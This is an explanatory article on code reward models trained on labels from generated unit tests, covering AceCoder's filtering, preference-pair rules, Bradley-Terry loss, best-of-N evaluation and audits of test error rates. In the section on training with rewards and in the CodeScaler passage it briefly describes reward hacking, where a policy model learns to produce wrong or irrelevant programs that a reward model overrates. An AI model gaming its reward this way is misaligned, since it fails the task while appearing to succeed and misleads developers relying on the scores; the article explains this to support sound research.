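# Code reward models trained on generated unit tests, and their evaluation by best-of-N selection

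## What code reward models and generated tests are

A code reward model is a neural network that takes a programming problem and a program that tries to solve it, and returns a score that should be higher when the program is more likely to be correct. It computes the score from the text alone, without running the program. Developers use these scores to choose among several programs that a language model has written for the same problem, and sometimes as the reward when training a language model to program better.

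A reward model needs many labelled examples of right and wrong programs to learn the difference between them. Reading the programs by hand would take too long, so developers run each one on tests and label it by the results. Since 2025, language models have often written the tests as well, so a label can depend on a test that no person has looked at.

### One problem, three programs, four tests

A small example problem is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list of whole numbers that contains at least two different values. For the list 5, 5, 4, the answer is 4.

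A language model, called the policy model (a term from reinforcement learning), writes three programs, called candidates, for this problem. Candidate A removes repeats, sorts the remaining numbers and returns the second-to-last. Candidate B does the same without removing repeats. Candidate C goes through the list once, keeping track of the two largest values so far. It starts both at zero, so it returns the wrong answer whenever the correct one is negative.

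A test is an input with the output that a correct program should give. Four tests produce these results:

| Input | Expected output | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | pass | pass | pass |
| 5, 5, 4 | 4 | pass | fail (returns 5) | pass |
| 9, 2, 9 | 2 | pass | fail (returns 9) | pass |
| −1, −4 | −4 | pass | pass | fail (returns 0) |
| **Pass rate** | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

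The pass rate is the fraction of the tests that a candidate passes. The strict binary label is positive only if the candidate passes every test, so A gets a positive label and B and C get negative ones. Programming contests apply the strict standard because a program like C, which passes three-quarters of the tests and works on lists without negative numbers, is still wrong.

Both measures depend on the tests. Without the last row of the table, C would pass every test and get a positive label. A mistaken test can also make a correct program fail. Suppose whoever wrote the second test overlooked the words about repeats and gave 5 as the expected output. A, the only correct program, would then fail that test, and B would pass it. Both would have a pass rate of 0.75, and no candidate would have a positive label.

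### Why language models write the tests

Labeling hundreds of thousands of programs requires many problems with tests, and the tests are scarce. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts the largest existing collection, TACO, at about 25,000 problems. Programming contests could supply more, since many of their problem statements and solutions are public, but most contest platforms do not publish their tests (*CodeContests+*; Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) concluded that for most problems the human-written tests are proprietary and impossible to scrape. Codeforces, one of the biggest platforms, shows tests after a contest but cuts off those longer than roughly 400 characters, so it does not fully show the large inputs needed to expose programs that are correct but far too slow.

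The figure of 25,000 also overstates the supply of human-written tests, because the largest supposedly human-tested set, *TACO*, already contained a good deal of machine-written material. Li, Fu and colleagues (2023) found that most problems in APPS, an older collection that they drew on, came with only the one or two tests printed in the problem description. They had GPT-4 write more inputs, ran 30 verified solutions on each input, and kept the cases where the outputs were consistent.

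Human-written tests can also miss errors. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) sampled 50 problems from each of several collections, all problems for which their model had written a program that passed the tests, and read one such program per problem. The program was wrong for 60% of the sampled problems in APPS and 30% of those in HumanEval, a standard benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems.

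Problems without trustworthy tests are available in almost any quantity, because a language model can write the problems as well as the tests. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a collection of 24,000 problems that have verified tests with two synthetic collections of 418,000 and 447,000 problems. Zeng and colleagues started with about 124,000 entries from existing collections of code and ended with about 87,000 problems and 1.38 million tests.

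It matters how much of a test the language model writes. For TACO, GPT-4 wrote only the inputs, and programs already known to be correct computed the outputs. Wang and colleagues similarly have a language model write a small program that produces inputs, including very large ones, and use a known solution to compute the outputs. Where no known solution exists, the language model must also state the expected output from its own understanding of the problem, and it can make a mistake like the 5 for the list 5, 5, 4. Here a generated test means an input with an expected output, written by a language model rather than by the problem's author. Benchmark tests are the ones that come with a benchmark such as HumanEval and serve as the reference for correctness, though they may be imperfect.

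### Two uses for a generated test

The first use of generated tests is to label training data. Developers sample many candidate solutions for many problems, run them on the tests, and train a reward model on labels derived from the results. For a new problem, the reward model scores each candidate from its text, without running any code or tests.

The second use, test-based selection, skips the reward model. A language model writes tests for each new problem, and the system runs every candidate on them and selects the one with the best results. This involves no training on labels, though developers may train the language model that writes the tests.

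In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call both generated tests and reward models "synthetic verifiers", since both stand in for tests that nobody has. They fail in different ways. Running candidate C on the list −1, −4 exposes its bug, but if no generated test contains a negative number, the tests will miss it. A reward model doesn't run the code, so it would have to detect the bug from the two zeros at the top of the program. It may well do so if its training data held many bugs of the same kind, but it may also score C too highly because its code is tidy. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), which deals with larger software repairs, similarly describes scoring without execution as needing few resources to run but less reliable and sometimes sensitive to style, and scoring by execution as grounded in the real environment but resource-intensive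 to set up and sometimes brittle.

Running the code is also not always an option. Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022) listed several reasons in *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*. A programmer who asks for a suggestion mid-project may have unfinished code that cannot run yet, or may not have its dependencies installed. Generated code might also delete files, so running it requires a sandbox. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) add in *Themis* that code with no outside dependencies is very rare in practice, and that test-based methods leave out most code in languages such as Rust, Go and Swift, which compile whole modules at a time. These are reasons to have reward models, but they do not show that the models score accurately.

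Papers in this field use the term "reward model" differently. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present CodeRM-8B, which generates unit tests, although its name and the paper's title suggest a model that scores programs. They call any language model that generates the tests a "reward model" because they treat the test results as the reward signal. *RM -RF* (2026) uses the term for a model that evaluates unit tests without running them. Inala and colleagues use "ranker" and note that earlier work said "verifier", while He and colleagues reserve "verifier" for rule-based checks such as test suites. In what follows, a code reward model is a trained model that scores a candidate program for a given problem without executing it. CodeRM-8B is therefore called a test generator, and choosing programs with its tests is called test-based selection.

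### Choosing one program out of N

Researchers usually evaluate a code reward model by best-of-N selection. The policy model writes N candidate programs for each problem in a benchmark, and the reward model scores them. Only the top-scoring candidate is run on the benchmark tests. The best-of-N score is the share of problems on which that candidate passes. Any other selector, including generated tests, can replace the reward model.

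A best-of-N score is hard to interpret without the oracle score and the greedy baseline. The oracle score, also known as pass@N or coverage, is the share of problems for which at least one of the N candidates is correct. No selector can exceed it, because a selector can only choose among those candidates. If the policy model had written only the incorrect candidates B and C for the second-largest problem, no reward model could have solved it. The greedy baseline is the policy model's score without selection. The model writes one program per problem, always choosing the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), and the benchmark tests check that program.

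Zeng and colleagues report all of these for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, averaged over several coding benchmarks. The greedy baseline was 40.9%. With 64 candidates per problem, the oracle score was 72.3%, so good selection could help a lot. A candidate taken at random from the 64 was correct only 36.4% of the time, because sampling different programs requires randomness, which makes the average program worse. Zeng and colleagues count a reward model as effective only if it beats the greedy baseline, so it has to improve on random selection by more than 4.5 points.

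### Scores as rewards in training

Reinforcement learning uses the same scores to train the policy model. The policy model writes programs, each program receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy model to make programs like the well-rewarded ones more probable. This cycle repeats many times. In test-reward RL, the reward comes from running tests, and the standard version is a strict binary label, which is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Many papers call this RLVR, for reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The word "verifiable" is slightly too strong, because, as *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) notes, the reward is reliable only if the tests are complete and their expected outputs are trustworthy.

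A code reward model can supply the reward instead, but Paul and colleagues observe that developers who train language models to write code mostly avoid reward models and rely on execution. In their survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), Masud, Wasi and colleagues recommend doing the same wherever usable tests exist. Reinforcement learning is also harder for a reward model than best-of-N selection, because the policy model changes in response to the scores instead of staying fixed. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of wrong program, training will make the policy model produce more programs of that kind, which researchers call reward hacking.

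### From filtering to trained reward models

Researchers selected programs by running tests before they used reward models for code. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 contest-programming system, could write up to millions of programs for one problem but submit only ten. Li and colleagues first ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them but could still leave tens of thousands. They then had a second model write additional inputs, without expected outputs. They grouped the programs that gave the same answers on these inputs and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest group. They reasoned that this group was more likely to be correct, because correct programs all behave alike while wrong ones fail in many ways.

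Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had the language model write the expected outputs too, because nobody who uses a coding assistant will supply tests for every request. They also saw that choosing well among a model's attempts could solve many more problems. One version of Codex, OpenAI's code model of the time, solved 33.5% of HumanEval with one attempt, but produced at least one correct program in 100 attempts for 77.4% of the problems. CodeT favours programs that pass many generated tests and agree with many other programs. With a stronger version of Codex, it raised the share of HumanEval problems solved with a single submission from 47.0% to 65.8%. On much harder contest problems, the share rose from 0.7% to 2.1%.

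In the same year, Inala and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict from the text whether a program would fail and in what way. To get the training labels, they sampled 100 programs for each training problem in APPS and ran them on the dataset's existing tests. Today this network would be called a code reward model. Using it to select among Codex's programs raised the success rate from 26% to 32% on HumanEval and from 36% to 42% on MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python tasks. On the APPS test problems the improvement was slight, from 3.8% to 4.5%.

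*Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) proposed taking functions from large collections of existing code and generating tests for them with a tool, so that training problems would no longer have to come from contests. For *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reward model on pass-or-fail test results, even though it could have used those results directly as the reward. The company argued that some problems had too few tests for the raw results to be reliable, and that a trained model would reduce the noise. On its internal test sets, reinforcement learning worked better with the reward model than with the raw results.

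In 2025 Zeng and colleagues used generated tests to train reward models. Language models wrote and filtered the 1.38 million tests, and running them on sampled programs yielded around 300,000 preference pairs, each made up of two candidate programs for the same problem, with one marked as better. Training on these pairs produced reward models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, which later papers use as a standard baseline. Paul and colleagues instead built much of their training data from code changes on GitHub, partly to score qualities such as security and readability that tests do not measure. Zhu and colleagues returned to the 24,000 problems with verified tests because they believe flawed or thin tests fail to separate good programs from bad and so produce noisy pairs.

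## How test results are turned into training labels

Running a program on a test gives a pass or a fail. To train a reward model, developers have to turn many of these results into a judgment about whole programs and decide how far to trust tests that a language model wrote. Zeng and colleagues described each of their decisions for AceCoder in detail. Zhu and colleagues, who built CodeScaler a year later, decided differently on most points.

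### From 124,006 entries to 1.38 million tests

AceCoder starts from 124,006 entries in three public collections of Python code. About 74,000 come from two collections that pair a programming instruction with a solution, and the other 50,000 are functions from public code. Many of the questions were too messy to check with tests, so Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, turn each entry into a new question in the style of LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The prompt required each question to be solvable with a single function, without a database or other outside resource.

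In the same reply, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 20 tests for the new question. Each test is one line of Python that calls the function on fixed inputs and compares the result with a fixed expected value. For the second-largest problem, a test could be `assert second_largest([5, 5, 4]) == 4`.

GPT-4o-mini produced the 4 without running any code. Zeng and colleagues say that it "imagines" the tests from its understanding of what the program should do. The prompt included the entry's original program, but that program answers the old question and may not fit the new one. They did not use it to compute expected outputs. AceCoder's tests are therefore the riskier kind, where the language model supplies both the input and the output. Zeng and colleagues describe the raw tests as severely hallucinated.

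To clean up the generated tests, the researchers had a larger coding model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write one program for each question. They ran this program on the question's tests and deleted every test it failed. If fewer than five tests were left, they dropped the question because they thought it was probably too ambiguous.

The filter left 87,149 questions and 1.38 million tests. The average number of tests per question fell from 18.26 to 15.87. Multiplying these averages by the question counts gives about 2.26 million tests originally written by GPT-4o-mini, so the filter removed nearly 900,000, either individually or along with their question.

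### What a surviving test records

A test that survives the filter agrees with the 32B model's program. It may still be wrong, because nobody checked that program.

Suppose the 32B model had answered the second-largest question with candidate B, the program that doesn't remove repeats. B fails the correct tests on the lists 5, 5, 4 and 9, 2, 9, so the filter would delete both tests. B and the correct candidate A would then get the same results on the remaining tests. If GPT-4o-mini had also written a mistaken test that expects 5 for the list 5, 5, 4, the filter would keep it because B passes it. A would fail that test, and the labels would favour the wrong program.

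A wrong test passes the filter only if two models from different companies make the same mistake, which is less likely than one model making it. But the models' errors are not independent, because a vague question or a detail that most programmers get wrong can mislead both in the same way. The filter also removes correct tests when they expose a bug in the 32B model's program. These are often the hard tests, which matter most in a reward model's training data.

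Paul and colleagues call this kind of checking circular consensus, cite AceCoder as an example, and warn that it produces brittle or mistaken tests. Other large collections also depend on agreement between models. For KodCode (447,000 synthetic problems), GPT-4o wrote both the solutions and the tests, and the developers ran the solutions against the tests. They also required the tests to reach every branch of the code, which does not guarantee that the tests cover every case. For rStarCoder (418,000 problems), GPT-4o wrote code that generates inputs, and a second model, QwQ-32B, wrote 16 solutions per problem. If a majority of the solutions gave identical outputs on the whole set of at least 50 inputs, the developers took those outputs as correct. Zhu and colleagues consider this more robust than KodCode's method but point out that it often discards challenging tests.

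Agreement does have some value because it rules out tests that contradict each other. Without the filter, one test could count repeats while another ignored them, and no program could pass both. After the filter, the 32B model's program passes every remaining test. Zeng and colleagues similarly describe the surviving tests as consistent with each other and so pointing to one implicit program. They also found that filtering improved the reward model's average best-of-N results.

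### From pass rates to preference pairs

Zeng and colleagues next sampled 16 programs to label for each question, about 1.4 million in all, from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. They later turned the same model into their 7B reward model, which therefore learned from its own base model's mistakes.

They ran the programs on the tests and computed the pass rates. Two programs for the same question make a preference pair only if they meet three conditions:

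- The better program's pass rate is above 0.8.
- The better program's pass rate exceeds the worse one's by more than 0.4.
- The worse program's pass rate is above 0.

The minimum of 0.8 excludes pairs in which the better program is still bad. A program that passes 60% of the tests is ahead of one that passes 10%, but a reward model should not give it a high score. The required gap excludes pairs with small differences, which may not mean that one program is more accurate, especially if some of the tests are wrong. The last condition excludes programs that pass no tests. Zeng and colleagues noticed that many of these had failed because of a small syntax error or a Python package missing from the test machine, so their score of zero did not measure how well they solved the problem.

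Together these conditions exclude more than each does alone. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so the worse program in a pair must always be below 0.6. A program with a pass rate from 0.6 to 0.8 can never appear in a pair, as the better program or as the worse one. Candidate C from the second-largest problem, with its pass rate of 0.75, falls in this range. Applied to the three candidates from that example, the rule gives one pair, A over B. (AceCoder would actually have dropped the question, because it had only four tests.)

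Many questions yield no pairs, either because all 16 programs pass every test, so none is worse than the others, or because no program has a pass rate above 0.8, which the better program in a pair must have. The remaining 46,618 questions yielded 307,509 pairs, an average of about 6.6 each.

### From pairs to a score

The reward model must give one number to one program, but a preference pair only tells it which of two programs is better. To get from pairs to numbers, Zeng and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians have used since 1952 to rank sports teams and other competitors from the results of their matches. Every competitor has a score r, and the probability that the first beats the second depends only on the difference between their scores:

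P(first beats second) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive difference gives almost 1. In training, the reward model scores both programs in a pair, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that these scores assign to the correct order:

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

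If the better program scores 2 points higher, σ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 1 point lower, σ is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the loss, and the slope of the loss is about six times as steep in the second case. Pairs the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further influence on the weights.

Pass rates determine which pairs enter the training set, but they do not appear in this formula. A pair with pass rates of 1.0 and 0.5 therefore counts exactly as much as a pair with pass rates of 1.0 and 0.1. Training can also always lower the loss slightly by moving the two scores further apart. A large difference between two scores therefore means that the model assigns a high probability to one program being better, not necessarily that the program is much better.

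The reward model that produces the score is an ordinary language model with a different final layer. It reads the question and the program token by token and computes a long list of numbers at each token. The list at the last token can depend on everything before it. Normally the final layer turns that list into probabilities for the next token. In a reward model, a linear layer instead multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score. Zeng and colleagues trained all the network's weights, not just those of the new layer, in one pass over the pairs. For the 7B model, this took 24 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

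A reward model can learn from these comparisons even though each program takes part in only a few. The network computes the score from the text, so what it learns from one program carries over to similar ones. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with a public ranking of chatbots, in which 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, enough to estimate a separate score for each chatbot. A reward model's training data has far too few comparisons per item for that. Sun and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions and with enough comparisons, the learned scores approach the true ones up to an added constant.

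### CodeScaler's strict pairs

Zhu and colleagues train CodeScaler with the same loss but use the strict binary label. Each pair ranks a positive program above a negative one, with no minimum gap in pass rate, so the negative program can be one that fails only one test out of fifty.

A strict rule needs good tests, and CodeScaler's main model does not use generated ones. Its 24,000 verified problems come from DeepCoder, a collection drawn mostly from programming contests. DeepCoder kept a problem only if it had at least five tests and an official solution passed them all. AceCoder's filter is similar, but it uses a program written by a language model in place of the official solution, and it deletes the tests that program fails rather than dropping the whole problem. CodeScaler's results therefore show what a reward model can learn from good labels, but they are weaker evidence about labels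 from generated tests.

CodeScaler also takes its candidates from a different source, a test-reward RL run on another model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The run lasted 250 steps, with eight programs sampled per problem at a time, and Zhu and colleagues kept the programs from after the first 100 steps. Because the policy model improves during training, these programs range from poor attempts to correct solutions. They gave 52,574 preference pairs, about a sixth as many as AceCoder has. CodeScaler needs fewer partly because it starts from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose reward model that already scores well on standard tests of such models, rather than from an ordinary language model.

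Zhu and colleagues then added pairs in which the worse program was written for a different problem, affecting about 30% of the samples. Such a program may be tidy and correct for its own problem. Without these pairs, a reward model could learn to favour good-looking code largely regardless of the question, and a policy model in reinforcement learning could exploit that by writing the same well-made but irrelevant program every time. Running tests gives the same protection without extra pairs, since a program that answers the wrong question almost always fails them.

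*Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses strict labels, partly because a pass rate depends on how many tests happen to cover a particular mistake. Candidate B, for example, got 0.5 because two of the four tests contained a repeated largest value. Without one of those two tests, the same program would have got 0.67.

Jiao and colleagues sample 64 programs per problem, divide them into groups of four, and keep only the groups that contain both correct and incorrect programs. They compare only programs with different labels, so a group with n₊ correct and n₋ incorrect programs yields n₊ × n₋ comparisons. (Their model reads the whole group and ranks it, so it is not a code reward model in the sense used here, but the labels work the same way.) By the same formula, 16 programs yield 64 pairs if half are correct, 15 if all but one are correct, and none if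 all are correct. Problems of medium difficulty therefore supply most of the training signal. Jiao and colleagues consider this an advantage because the model can solve these problems sometimes but not reliably.

### Five programs under both rules

The following example is an illustration and does not come from either paper. Five programs for one question pass 16, 14, 8, 4 and 0 of its 16 tests, so their pass rates are 1.0, 0.875, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Five programs can form ten pairs, and six of them are worth listing:

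| Pair | Gap in pass rate | AceCoder's rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 over 14 | 0.125 | no | yes |
| 16 over 8 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 16 over 4 | 0.75 | yes | yes |
| 16 over 0 | 1.0 | no | yes |
| 14 over 8 | 0.375 | no | no |
| 14 over 4 | 0.625 | yes | no |

The other four pairs (14 over 0, 8 over 4, 8 over 0 and 4 over 0) satisfy neither rule. AceCoder's rule gives three pairs and the strict rule gives four.

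AceCoder's three pairs train the reward model to separate good programs from clearly bad ones. The program with 14 passes appears only once, as the better one. If the two tests it failed are correct, it has a bug, and none of the pairs trains the reward model to lower its score for that bug. If the two tests are wrong, the program may be correct, and AceCoder's rule has treated it properly. With 16 tests, a program can fail three and still count as the better one, so the rule allows for several mistaken tests.

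The strict rule ranks the same program below the one with 16 passes. To get this pair right, the reward model has to detect a bug that shows up in only two tests. Best-of-N selection often requires this when several candidates are nearly right. But the pair's label depends on those two tests. If they are wrong, and the program with 16 passes happens to make the same mistake, the reward model learns to prefer the wrong program.

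The pair that ranks 16 passes over 0 is less useful. The program with no passes may be hopeless, or it may have imported a package that the test machine lacked, in which case the reward model learns about packages rather than correctness. The strict rule also labels all four failing programs wrong without ranking them, though a programmer would much rather repair the one with 14 passes than the one with 4.

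Whether a program should have to pass every test to be labeled positive depends on the tests. If they are thorough and correct, there is little reason to accept a program that fails some of them. If GPT-4o-mini generated them, a single wrong expected output can cause every correct program to be labeled negative, so it makes sense to tolerate some failures. When Zhu and colleagues labeled every program with a pass rate above 0.7 as positive, the resulting reward model did slightly worse than the one trained with the strict rule, but they used verified tests, for which tolerance is least useful.

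### Labels for single programs

A developer can also train the reward model as a classifier, using single programs labeled "correct" or "incorrect" instead of pairs. Inala and colleagues trained their 2022 ranker this way. The classifier outputs a probability p that the program is correct. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is −log p for a correct program and −log(1 − p) for an incorrect one. If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the program is correct and 2.30 when it is not.

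The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this an outcome reward model. The standard version it describes makes a prediction at every token of the answer, trains each prediction against the same final label, and combines them into one score at the end. The book adds that open-source training tools support these models less well than models that learn from pairs, which may be one reason pairs are so common.

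A language model can also act as the classifier without a new layer, by answering in words. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to judge repairs to large software projects. The model reads the problem and the full record of an AI agent's attempt to fix it, then outputs YES or NO. The labels come from running tests that should pass once the repair is in place. The loss is the usual next-token cross-entropy, applied only to that one word.

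For the score, Shum and colleagues don't use the word itself. They read off the probabilities that the model gives to the two words and compute

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The remaining 0.2, which is spread over all other words, is ignored. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes a verifier for software repairs that uses the same formula. The score also equals σ(log P(YES) − log P(NO)), where σ is the sigmoid function. The Bradley-Terry loss uses the same function to compare two programs rather than two answers about one program.

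Sun and colleagues argue that either approach can produce a usable reward model. To pick the best of several answers, a reward model only has to rank them correctly. A good classifier's raw output, before the sigmoid, also does this.

### What pairs and single labels can express

Labeling programs individually uses more of the data than pairing them. AceCoder's pairing rule left 40,531 questions without a pair, and a classifier could have learned from every program for those questions. Individual labels also let developers choose the ratio of positive to negative examples, which pairs don't allow because each contains exactly one better and one worse program. Shum and colleagues compared several ratios and chose two positive examples for each negative one.

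A classifier can lower its loss by learning how hard each problem is, which is useless for selection. Suppose nine out of ten programs are correct for an easy problem and one out of ten for a hard one. A model that ignores the programs and scores every candidate 0.9 on the easy problem and 0.1 on the hard one has an average cross-entropy of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for scoring every program 0.5. But it cannot choose among candidates for the same problem, because it gives them all the same score. The Bradley-Terry loss would not reward this model, because the difference between the scores of two programs for the same problem would always be zero and the loss would stay at 0.69.

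The same cancellation means that scores for different problems may not be comparable. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to all the scores for a problem doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, even if the constant is different for each problem. Suppose a reward model gives the correct program 5 and the wrong one 3 on one problem, and gives the correct program −4 and the wrong one −6 on another. Both differences are 2, so both pairs have a loss of 0.13, but the wrong program for the first problem scores 7 points higher than the correct program for the second.

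Scores from a reward model trained on pairs have no fixed zero across problems. This does not affect best-of-N selection, which only compares candidates for the same problem. But a developer cannot use the scores to judge whether the best candidate is good enough to submit. If all the candidates are wrong, one of them still ranks first, and its score may not look unusual. By contrast, a score of 0.9 from a classifier should mean that about nine in ten programs with that score are correct, although a badly trained classifier can be far off.

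Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine the scores of several reward models, which makes no sense if each model has its own zero, so they added a small multiple of (r_better + r_worse)² to the loss as a penalty. The square is 64 for scores of 5 and 3 but 0 for scores of 1 and −1, though both pairs differ by 2. The penalty therefore moves zero toward the midpoint between the scores of the better and worse programs in each pair. Paul and colleagues use a penalty of this form in their code reward models, because such models score unreliably outside their normal range. This only partly solves the problem, because the midpoint depends on which programs were paired. Zero is a much higher standard when correct programs are paired with near misses than when they are paired with hopeless ones.

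Another remedy would be to pair programs across problems. Sun and colleagues note that the theory doesn't require both answers in a pair to respond to the same prompt. They show that comparing answers across prompts can even make noisy human preferences more reliable, because the answers tend to differ more in quality. Strict test labels would suit such pairs, since a correct program for one problem is, in a clear sense, better than an incorrect program for another. These pairs would put scores for different problems on a common scale, but the reward model could again reduce its training loss by learning which problems are hard. CodeScaler's added negatives differ from these pairs because the reward model scores both programs against the same question, even though one was written for another problem.

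Pairs can also rank programs that are all imperfect, as AceCoder's pair 14 over 4 does. They also suit qualities with no natural pass mark, such as readability, which Paul and colleagues want to score. A developer can often tell which of two programs is more readable, but would find it much harder to set a threshold for readability.

A wrong test affects pairs and single labels differently. In the example of finding the second-largest number, a test wrongly expected 5 for the list 5, 5, 4, so no program passed every test. Under the strict rule, a question with no positive program yields no pairs, so the mistake only removes that question from the training data. With single labels, the question stays in the training data, and the correct candidate A is labeled incorrect.

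## How often the labels are wrong, and what the errors do to the trained model

Tests can mislabel a program in two ways, both of which came up in the second-largest problem. In a false accept, a wrong program such as candidate C passes because no test exposes its bug. In a false reject, a correct program fails because a test has the wrong expected output. The false accept rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, and the false reject rate is the share of correct programs that fail.

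Zhu and colleagues give an example of a false accept from rStarCoder, the collection whose expected outputs come from a majority of 16 model-written solutions. The problem is to count the ways to plant 2n − 2 flowers of four types in a row so that exactly n flowers of one type stand together, for any n from 3 to 30. The tests stop at n = 9. Zhu and colleagues constructed a program that builds the rows flower by flower and never reuses an earlier result, so each extra flower roughly doubles its work. It passes at n = 9, where it has about 33,000 cases to go through, but at n = 30 it would have more than 10¹⁷ and would run out of time. They suspect that the automatic check discarded the tests with larger inputs because the 16 solutions failed to agree on them.

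More tests make false accepts rarer, but under the strict rule they also make false rejects more common, because a correct program is rejected if any test is wrong. Suppose each test independently has a 5% chance of a wrong expected output. With 16 tests, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, and every correct program then gets a negative label. If a program may fail three of the 16 tests, as AceCoder's rule allows for the better program in a pair, the chance of rejecting a correct program drops below 1%.

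### Why hard problems get the worst positive labels

The false accept rate is not the share of positive labels that are wrong. That share also depends on how many wrong programs the policy model writes. Let s be the policy model's success rate, a the false accept rate and b the false reject rate. By Bayes' rule,

share of positives that are wrong = (1 − s)a / ((1 − s)a + s(1 − b))

In an invented example, a policy model with a 20% success rate generates 1,000 programs, and the tests have a false accept rate of 20% and a false reject rate of 10%. The tests accept 160 of the 800 wrong programs and 180 of the 200 correct ones, so 47% of the 340 positive labels are wrong. The next table repeats the calculation for other success rates, keeping the false reject rate at 10%.

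| Success rate of the policy model | Wrong among positives, false accept rate 20% | Wrong among positives, false accept rate 5% | Correct among negatives, false accept rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 1% | 33% |
| 50% | 18% | 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 47% | 18% | 3% |
| 5% | 81% | 51% | 1% |

Positive labels from the same tests are accurate on easy problems but mostly wrong on hard ones. Negative labels are less accurate on easy problems, where the policy model is usually right and a third of the programs labeled wrong are actually correct. A stronger policy model therefore improves the positive labels and worsens the negative ones.

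### What happened when programmers checked the tests

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, had people check generated tests, using 300 Python programs from a pipeline in which language models, by default DeepSeek-V3, write the problems, the programs and the tests. The generated tests had accepted 200 of the programs and rejected 100. Junior coding experts judged whether the tests for each problem were correct and complete, then wrote more tests for edge cases and error handling. Two senior experts reviewed these added tests and fixed or extended them. Each program then ran on all three sets of tests.

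Excluding 27 cases in which they were unsure, the experts found 21% of the generated tests correct and complete, 53.6% correct but incomplete, and about a quarter mistaken. Incomplete tests were more common than mistaken ones, so false accepts should be more common than false rejects. But false rejects were not rare, since 49% of the programs that failed the generated tests passed the junior experts' tests.

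To measure how well two sets of tests agree, Gureja and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. Two sets of tests that each pass a random half of the programs would still agree on half of them. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of programs on which the two sets agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes a program. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Between the junior and senior experts' tests it was 0.77. Between the generated and the expert-written tests it was 0.07.

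A positive label from the generated tests was very weak evidence that a program would pass the expert tests. If the 0.07 and the 49% refer to the same expert tests and to all 300 programs, about 57% of the programs accepted by the generated tests passed the expert tests, compared with 49% of the rejected ones. The two sets of tests would agree on about 55% of the programs, compared with 51% by chance.

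Mistaken expected outputs cannot be the main reason for the gap, because kappa rose only to 0.09 when Gureja and colleagues kept just the problems whose generated tests the experts had judged correct. Part of the gap may come from the experts, who wrote tests for error handling. A problem statement may not ask for error handling, so some accepted programs may have failed for lacking it. The audit also used a weak set of generated tests. Its prompt asked for at least three per problem, whereas AceCoder has about 16 per question after filtering. The audit is good evidence that a few unfiltered tests make poor labels, but its percentages do not apply to AceCoder.

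*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) estimates that 14% to 22% of tests generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 assert hallucinated behaviour, meaning that their expected outputs are wrong. If 15% of tests were wrong and the mistakes were independent, only about 7% of questions with 16 unfiltered tests would have no wrong test. An error rate like this would explain why Zeng and colleagues needed a filter. Current models presumably make fewer such mistakes, but AceCoder, KodCode and rStarCoder all rely on tests from the GPT-4o generation or on solutions from models of about that age.

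### Training program writers on filtered programs

Gureja and colleagues also measured how the choice of tests affects a trained model. Their model writes programs instead of scoring them, so the results bear on reward models only indirectly. They fine-tuned Command 7B, a base model from Cohere, to imitate 70,000 programs that had passed generated tests, and used the same number of programs for every filter. They then measured how many benchmark problems the model solved in one attempt, averaged over six benchmarks and three training runs.

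Filtering with harder tests raised the score. The simplest prompt gave the test-writing model only the problem. A richer prompt also included a program and some existing tests, and the model had to target edge cases and untested logic. Filtering with the tests from this prompt raised the score by 3 points. A third prompt included several programs, and the model had to write tests that at least one of them would fail. This added another point.

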